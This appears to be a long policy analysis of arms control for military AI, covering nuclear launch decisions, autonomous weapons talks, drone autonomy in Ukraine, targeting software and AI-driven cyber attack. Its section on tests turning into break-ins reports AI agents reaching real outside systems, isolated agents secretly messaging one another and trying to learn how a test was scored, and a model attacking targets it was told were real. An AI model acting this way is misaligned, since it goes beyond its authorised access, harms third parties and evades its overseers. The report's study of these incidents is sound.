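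Jensen and colleagues got a very different result by asking separate questions instead of running games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

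The two studies count different things, which explains part of the gap. A model that had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of sixteen-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. The rest must come from other differences. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, and every game produced a winner. GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies.

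Neither study shows what a real government's system would do. The models had only the information in a prompt, and no lives were at stake. Payne assigned his simulated leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, and built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effects of other details. All his players were models, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the results cannot establish that people would be more careful. Jensen and colleagues also used a multiple-choice format that left out options such as asking for more information.

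The results do strengthen the case that a leader would be unwise to hand control of the arsenal to AI, since the leader would want to know in advance what it would do. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

### A promise nobody can check

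The transparency-security trade-off is about as severe here as it can be. To confirm that no program could order a launch, an inspector would have to trace the path from the sensors to the weapons, and would learn how an enemy might cut it. Satellites and spies are not a reliable substitute for inspection. Perimeter entered service in 1985, but the Western public first heard about it in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it.

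Breakout time gives little protection. Engineers could quickly write a crude automatic trigger. A trigger that generals would trust with the whole arsenal would need years of testing, but rivals could easily miss that work because it would look like ordinary modernisation of a command system.

If the gain from cheating is negative, however, the limit holds under Coe and Vaynman's formula even if cheating can't be detected. Each state keeps its weapons under human control out of self-interest, whether or not it can see what the others are doing. The low-value criterion therefore gives the right answer for states with secure arsenals, as it does for weapons on the moon.

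The pledge can still be worth having. A mistaken launch by China would kill Americans and bring retaliation on China, so each country cares about the other's restraint. If either suspected the other of automating launch decisions, it might shorten its own procedures in response. A public statement from a rival is weak reassurance, but it requires no sacrifice and gives diplomats something specific to ask about. "A human decides" is also a clear rule, of the kind that Scharre and Lamberth think soldiers can recognise.

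The pledge may matter most inside governments. Proposals such as Lowther and McGiffin's will return as missiles get faster, and an official who opposes them can point to a commitment the president has already made. In December 2024 the US Congress enacted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A later Congress could repeal that statement, but it would have to do so publicly.

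### When advice amounts to a decision

States' self-interest keeps AI away from the launch order but not out of warning and advice, where it has real military value. Software that detected an attack sooner could give a leader more time, and software that recognised a false alarm, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, could prevent a disaster. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a disarmament forum this year feared AI in defence systems would instead leave leaders less time to weigh their options. Both could happen, since a government that receives its warning sooner may also expect a faster answer from its commanders.

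Even with an excellent warning system, somebody has to make a difficult judgement about whether an alarm is real. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm a century. About ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false. In a crisis year, when the chance of attack had risen to one in ten, an alarm would be real about nine times out of ten. The sensor data would be the same in both years, so the right response would depend on how likely an attack had seemed beforehand, which is a political question.

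Petrov could make that judgement because he had reasons to doubt the machine. The satellites were new, and the attack they indicated made little military sense. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would find it much harder to overrule, so a rare mistake would be more likely to go unchallenged. If an AI system also summarised the intelligence and ranked the options, that officer, or the president, would have less independent evidence to check it against.

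Language models add a problem of their own, because the same question can get different answers and a leader who asks once sees only one. Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers depended on the country named in the question. On average the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrines. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

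None of this would break the 2024 pledge. A president who had three minutes, saw only what the software presented and approved its first recommendation would still have kept human control over the decision, as Biden and Xi worded it. The British and French promise covers this case better because it includes actions "critical to informing" a decision, and the United States used almost the same words in its 2022 nuclear review. But a government could say that a program that filters radar data is not "critical" as long as an officer looks at the result.

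A more demanding rule would require evidence from a second source that did not pass through the same AI system, and would give the officer who assesses it the authority to say no. States could adopt such a rule on their own. The United States, for example, has long sought confirmation from both satellites and radar. But states would have little chance of checking whether a rival had done the same, and with this rule the rival might see an advantage in cutting out the second source.

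## Human control of autonomous weapons and major military operations

Governments have their own reasons to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Those reasons are weaker in a conventional war, where an army that waits for a person to approve every attack will miss some targets and lose some drones to jamming. A state that accepted limits on autonomous weapons would therefore give up some military effectiveness.

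### A ban for some weapons, rules for the rest

The UN describes an *autonomous weapon* as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention (quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A person still switches it on and sends it somewhere, but its sensors and software determine what it hits. This definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers into a truck by video link, but it includes some old and fairly uncontroversial machines. The Phalanx gun on American warships, for example, has been able to detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself since 1980, because sailors would react too slowly.

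Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want to ban those whose effects operators cannot foresee and those that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). For the rest, the ICRC has proposed limiting the type of target and the area and duration of an attack, and requiring a supervisor who can step in.

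A ban on unpredictable weapons meets the low-value criterion and should be easy to keep, because armies don't want such weapons. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. China has described an even narrower forbidden category, of weapons that hardly any general would order. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without any human involvement, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it teaches itself abilities its makers did not expect.

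Rules on human judgement would cover many more weapons, but their strength depends on the wording. Pentagon policy, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate.

### The Geneva talks

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on particular weapons, including the one on blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN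 agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

At the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. France and Germany had joined an earlier call for negotiations, but Britain had not, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

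The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By two in the morning, supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

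The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an "instrument", and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. This mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023, which covered only elements of an agreement. But the United States and Russia can each still veto a treaty.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so support is easier to see there, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for one, 3 voted against and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later a similar text passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in opposing this one. This year's resolution won 163 votes (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA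 resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Wan and colleagues think the willing states should write a treaty without the others, as the sponsors of the cluster-munitions convention did. These states would agree on the goal first, set a deadline, and make decisions by vote. The treaty would at first bind mainly the states least likely to build autonomous weapons. Wan and colleagues hope it would also damage the reputation of any state outside the treaty that used them.

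### What Trump and Xi agreed

After the Washington summit in September 2026, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

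Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building, partly because they lack verification and enforcement and partly because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. They are meant to prevent accidental escalation. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, for example, a call, which requires neither side to give up a capability, might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

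Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" ("super intelligence"), the administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

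This is one American official's description of a conversation, not a joint text. China's account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, confirms the broader principle that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can continue their dialogue on AI, but it does not mention major military actions. Udinmwen (2026) remarks in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

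An invasion is surely a "major military action", but a border skirmish may not be, and it is hard to say whether an attack by 500 cheap drones would count. Bessent's second version covers only the launch of an operation, so it might allow software to choose the targets afterwards. "Involved" is also a weak word, since a president who orders a war is involved in it. If the understanding means no more than this, neither country would have to change much. Judging by recent wars, AI is most useful for guiding individual drones and choosing targets quickly, and the understanding may not restrict either use.

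### Jammed drones in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. Jammers near the target can cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres. Ukraine and Russia have responded with software that takes over for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone tracks it and steers into it even if the link fails.

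Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but an army at war would find even half that improvement hard to refuse.

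A drone that attacks a target chosen by a person would be legal under many proposed rules. A drone that looks for its own target needs better software but can use the same airframe, camera and explosive. Activists say such drones have struck in a few places but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. In August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines that target people, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

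Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that receive commands and send video through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The drone trails the cable behind it, sometimes for 20 kilometres or more. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it lets a person control the drone for the whole flight. That should make a limit on autonomy easier to accept. But each drone still needs a pilot, so an army short of trained pilots would gain a great deal from software that let one person send out fifty drones.

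### A thousand targets in a day

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff pick targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This figure does not show how much of the speed came from AI, since planners may have listed many of the targets months earlier. Still, a commander who can strike air defences and missile launchers before the enemy moves them has a large advantage.

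On the same day, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation which found that Maven had probably processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for over a decade. Newsweek says that press reports citing American officials also attribute the strike to ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

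Neither Maven nor a Tomahawk is an autonomous weapon in the UN's sense, because people approve the targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not have covered the Minab strike. A rule requiring militaries to check recent evidence of what a building is used for before attacking it would have made a difference. But checking takes time, and militaries use software like Maven mainly for speed.

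### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 gives some idea of how much the American government values its freedom to use AI as it chooses. The AI company Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

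The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic later sued. Maven was reportedly still running Claude when the war with Iran began the day after Trump's order (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The government was therefore willing to cut off a supplier it was relying on in combat.

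The Pentagon said at the time that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, it accepted this disruption to keep an option open, which suggests that it would resist a treaty restricting the same option. But Anthropic's terms restricted only the United States, whereas a treaty would also restrict China. The Pentagon also objected to a private company setting the limits. On the day of Trump's order, it signed an agreement with OpenAI that, according to OpenAI, included human responsibility for the use of force. The Pentagon could apparently accept that principle when it matched existing American law and policy.

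### Same drone, different software

Limits on software are especially hard to verify for drones, because an update can remove the need for a pilot's approval without changing the hardware. Once a state has written and tested the software, it can break the limit within hours or days, and satellites would not detect the change.

Coe and Vaynman's formula shows how serious this is. If an attempt to break the limit is certain to succeed within one period, then λ = 1 and their condition becomes

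δS ≥ −k + δG

The chance of detection, τ, no longer matters because there is no time to catch the cheater before breakout. A deal then holds only if it saves roughly as much as cheating would gain. In the earlier example with G = 5, S would have to be about 4.9 instead of 2. S is likely to be small for autonomous drones, because autonomy is attractive partly for being cheap, whereas a deal on battleships saved governments a fortune. The model also assumes that a successful cheater reveals itself, but a state could use autonomous drones for months while claiming that pilots were flying them.

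The gain from cheating may not last long, though, because a rival can update its own drones almost as quickly. Two states at peace might therefore keep such a limit even though neither could check whether the other was complying. But a state that is losing a war has less reason to worry about how its enemy will respond.

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests inspecting only part of the weapon. Designers would divide its systems into closed zones, which stay secret, and open zones, which inspectors may examine. The part that fires the weapon would be in an open zone, and inspectors would trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a closed zone, they would have to assume that AI might send it. They would also record a *hash* of the approved code, a short string of characters that changes if the code does, so that a later check would reveal any alteration.

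This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, since a state could hide how its drones recognise targets. It could work for a few large aircraft that rarely change. But Ukraine and Russia build drones by the million and revise their software constantly, so the approved hash would soon be out of date. Another problem is that a drone that must finish its attack after losing contact has to take its final commands from its own tracking software, which a state would want to keep in a closed zone.

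### Keeping a record of each decision

Inspectors could instead check attacks after they happen. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that states keep a sealed record of every attack, showing what the operator saw and ordered, and when. The state would give an international body only a hash of each record. If another country alleged that a machine had acted alone, the state would release the record of that attack, and inspectors would confirm that it matched the hash.

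The state would reveal nothing in routine cases, and it could not easily invent a record after an accusation. But the record would show that someone pressed a button, but not that the person had time to think. An operator in a campaign like the one in Iran could approve targets all day on the software's advice and still leave perfect records. Jamming could also leave the record incomplete. The control station would have proof that the pilot marked a truck before the link failed, but if the drone then switched to an ambulance, evidence of the switch would probably burn with the drone.

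Such records would be most useful when one state wants to prove its innocence to another. For instance, after an incident in the South China Sea, the United States could use one to show China that human error or a machine malfunction had caused an attack. The incident channel agreed in September would be an obvious place to present it.

### A ban on machines that hunt people

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a clearer boundary than a general rule on human judgement. It would still allow autonomous weapons to attack missiles, radars and tanks, but drafters would have to settle whether attacking a tank counts as targeting people, since tanks have crews.

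Violations of such a ban would also leave more evidence than violations of a general rule. Armies often recover enemy drones that failed to explode, and engineers can examine their software without asking the enemy for access. Software that searches for human figures and attacks them is strong evidence of a violation, but not conclusive, because a drone may also need to recognise people to avoid them. The evidence comes only after the weapon is in use, so it can help states punish a violation but not prevent it.

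Complying with a ban would be a greater military disadvantage than it first appears. In Ukraine, vehicles near the front attract drones so quickly that soldiers often move on foot in twos and threes, and a ban would protect those soldiers from autonomous weapons. Piloted drones could still attack them, so an army with enough pilots or fibre-optic cable would lose little by complying. A state would be most tempted to break the ban in a long war, if it was running out of pilots while its enemy kept sending infantry.

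## Limits on autonomous cyber attack

An AI system that breaks into a computer network leaves much less to examine than a crashed drone does. Engineers can take the drone apart to find out whether it was hunting for people, but the AI model stays on a server that may be in another country.

States could agree to ban building AI models that can attack networks, or to ban governments from holding them. They could also allow such models but put some targets off limits, such as hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons. These limits differ a great deal in how likely they are to survive cheating, mainly because a government can see an attack on its hospitals but cannot see a model stored on a rival's computer.

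### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a way in.

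They left no way into Zero Energy, the much harder range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested on it.

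| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research during the runs, testing ideas and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before.

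Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly that of an attacker who already has a foothold but no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. No security staff were watching, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.

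These conditions matter less for a government than for a criminal. A state with its own copy of a model can remove the safeguards, and its spies are practised at gaining initial access to networks. The absence of defenders matters more, because important military networks have them. Still, the skill carries over to real software. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

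Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. AISI tracks how long a task leading models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

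### What governments would give up

A government can use hacking every day to read a rival's messages or sabotage its projects, whereas it uses a battleship mostly in wartime. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. In war, attacks that run from start to finish without people could disable far more systems at once. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, predicts that such attacks will help with military objectives such as invasions and make it harder for people to calm a crisis.

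Spy agencies already want the new models. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and attacks foreign networks, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, despite Trump's February order against the company's products. In June the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency use the model. The headline *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) may overstate the evidence. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, notes that it was unclear whether the NSA was actively hacking with Mythos.

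The American government also tried to control who else could have such models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency had been using it to look for weaknesses in software, according to California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which relays a New York Times story.

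The episode shows that a government can halt a leading model within days when it wants to. It is weaker evidence that a treaty could do the same. Export controls keep a capability from foreigners, and a government that values the models enough to disrupt its own spies' work this way is unlikely to give them up.

### A limit on building the models

OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra as a general model, not as a hacking tool. It also writes ordinary software, and a model that can find and repair faults in code can usually find faults to exploit. Developers cannot reliably remove one skill and keep the other. A ban on building models that can attack networks would therefore amount to a training cap, and would burden civilian developers just as much as a cap would.

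Governments could instead agree that companies must build in safeguards and check who their customers are. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. Such a rule would leave each state free to use the models itself, so governments would give up little by obeying it. Neither Washington nor Beijing benefits when criminals can hack hospitals cheaply. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that China's intelligence chief has voiced similar concerns.

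Open models are the weakness of this rule, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts them about four months behind the leading closed models overall and about seven months behind on The Last Ones. They can also be much cheaper to run. A long test on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek may have been less capable.

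In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to criminals combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Safeguards on closed models can therefore give defenders a few months to repair their software, which is useful but achieves much less than arms control would.

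### Why a ban on possession would fail

Cyber weapons are much harder to see than warships, as Coe and Vaynman noted, and AI widens the difference. A state could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. It could run the copy without a conspicuous data centre, since a dozen attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Breakout would take about as long as copying the files, so a deal would need very close monitoring. In the bargaining model, a deal is possible despite fast breakout if inspectors can watch closely enough without learning anything else that a rival could exploit. But inspectors looking for a hidden copy would learn such things, because they would have to search the state's most secret computers.

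Even a state that did not want to attack anyone would have reason to cheat. An army can issue gas masks without owning any gas, but the best way to test whether a network can withstand an AI attacker is to attack it with one. The NSA reportedly found several flaws in its own systems when it tested them with Mythos, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026). If the United States gave up such models, criminals with open models could still find flaws like these.

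Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, then researchers at the US Army's cyber institute, explained the absence of treaties before any of this happened. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, gave four reasons:

- states cannot measure each other's strength, because nobody can count weapons that are only code, and many tools work against a single target;
- they cannot predict what new techniques will do, so a treaty might be out of date before the ink dried;
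- they cannot check compliance without opening all their networks, since anyone can write malicious software almost anywhere;
- they would struggle to punish a violation, because they have to identify the culprit and then find a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event.

Inspection is the worst of these problems. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads that remained covered, but a software flaw is only information, so inspectors can't verify it without learning what it is. Their government can then repair its own systems or use the flaw itself.

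A leak from the NSA showed how much harm the exposure of one hacking tool can do. For years the agency had used the tool, EternalBlue, to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft repaired the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, attackers whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea used it in a worm that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An honest inspection of the NSA would have exposed EternalBlue and many other tools.

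Spying is a poor substitute for inspection here. A satellite can photograph a missile silo from orbit, whereas a spy who checks a network has to break in. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the victim may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so verification could cause the crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

AI has weakened two of their arguments. A test like Zero Energy does measure strength, at least for a model that a state is willing to hand over. If a model can find new flaws for a few hundred dollars, any one secret flaw is worth less, and a state might mind less about revealing it, but inspectors would still learn how the state's networks fit together. AI has also strengthened their point about prediction, since anyone drafting a treaty around GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have badly underestimated the models AISI tested in November.

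The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* argues that nuclear arms control once looked equally hopeless. It became possible after sensors improved and new ideas emerged about what to restrict. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and negotiators later built agreements around what such sensors could detect. A stored model gives off nothing like radioactive dust, so the comparison doesn't show that a ban on possession could be verified. It does suggest restricting activities that leave traces, which in cyberspace usually means attacks.

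### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The United States and China have tried to limit what hackers do rather than what tools they have. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Each could still spy on the other's government and armed forces, and there were no inspectors. The Wilson Center's *Arms Control in Cyberspace* quotes Obama asking, "Are words followed by actions?" Some hoped that further talks would lead to a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

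Chinese hacking fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the number of networks it saw Chinese groups break into had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. FireEye's count covered all kinds of spying, not just commercial theft.

Analysts disagree about the cause. Some credit American pressure. Prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and officials were threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. Others give more weight to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for companies on the side. Much of the theft may instead have continued undetected, as the work passed from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security.

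By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the ministry to steal from technology companies and their clients in at least a dozen countries. The charges covered hacking from 2006 to 2018, so at least some of the theft may never have stopped. China denied the accusations. Ford (2022), who had been the State Department's senior arms control official late in Trump's first term, called such theft an "indispensable component" of China's programme to acquire foreign technology.

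American pressure explains the timing best, though not completely. China had something to lose in 2015, when sanctions were only a threat. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs anyway, so China had less to lose by breaking the promise. If this is right, a pledge about behaviour can restrain a state even when the behaviour is profitable, but only while the other side still has a penalty to threaten. The pledge was also unusually hard to police, because investigators had to show both who had broken in and that a Chinese company had benefited.

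### UN norms and the problem of attribution

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms at the UN. Under these norms, as China-US Focus recounts, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or interfere with the emergency teams that respond to cyber attacks, and they should help victims that ask for it. Later UN reports confirmed the norms, and in 2025 governments agreed to create a permanent forum to discuss them, but there are still no inspectors or penalties to enforce them.

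Five months after the experts agreed, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020, nearly five years later, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied involvement. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in US energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to prepare to cause damage in a future war. China denied this. Hiding in a network without damaging it may not violate the norm, which concerns damage.

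*Attribution* means working out who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the code with earlier attacks, trace the servers involved and look for habits such as working hours. Governments can also draw on their own spying. Attribution has improved, but a careful attacker can plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their code resemble North Korea's, but American prosecutors later charged Russian officers. Borghard and Lonergan add that an injured state must convince other members of a treaty, some of which cannot check the evidence themselves.

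Autonomous attacks will probably make attribution harder. If a model builds new tools for each target, investigators will have fewer familiar ones to recognise. A model can also work at any hour, so the timing of an attack reveals less about where the attackers are. Many attackers may use the same few models, so identifying the model might not identify the attacker. However, a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, where the company can record who gave it which instructions. The company would have no such record if a spy agency ran a private copy.

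### When a test becomes a break-in

Until this year, a government that traced an intrusion to its source could usually assume that a person had ordered it, even if the damage spread further than intended. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real outside systems while their developers or independent testers were testing their skills. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

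In the largest case, in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other break-ins, by Claude models. Anthropic staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

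AISI had an accident of its own on 28 July, while comparing two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations online, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of those runs involved Mythos 5 and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was real, the model attacked just as often. In September AISI found that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

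Nobody ordered these attacks, but some could have looked deliberate to the victim. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to an American firm with government contracts, and find a capable intruder exploring the controls. They could no longer tell from the source of the attack whether anybody had intended it. If the United States explained that a test had gone wrong, that might be true, but a government would also say so if it were caught making a deliberate attack.

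### Hospitals, nuclear command and notice of accidents

Restrictions on targets avoid the worst problems of a ban on possession. States could keep their models and the undisclosed software flaws they know about, and a hospital would notice that its computers had stopped without help from foreign inspectors. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in 2019 that limits on certain civilian targets might be possible even where weapons treaties were unworkable (cited in Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021).

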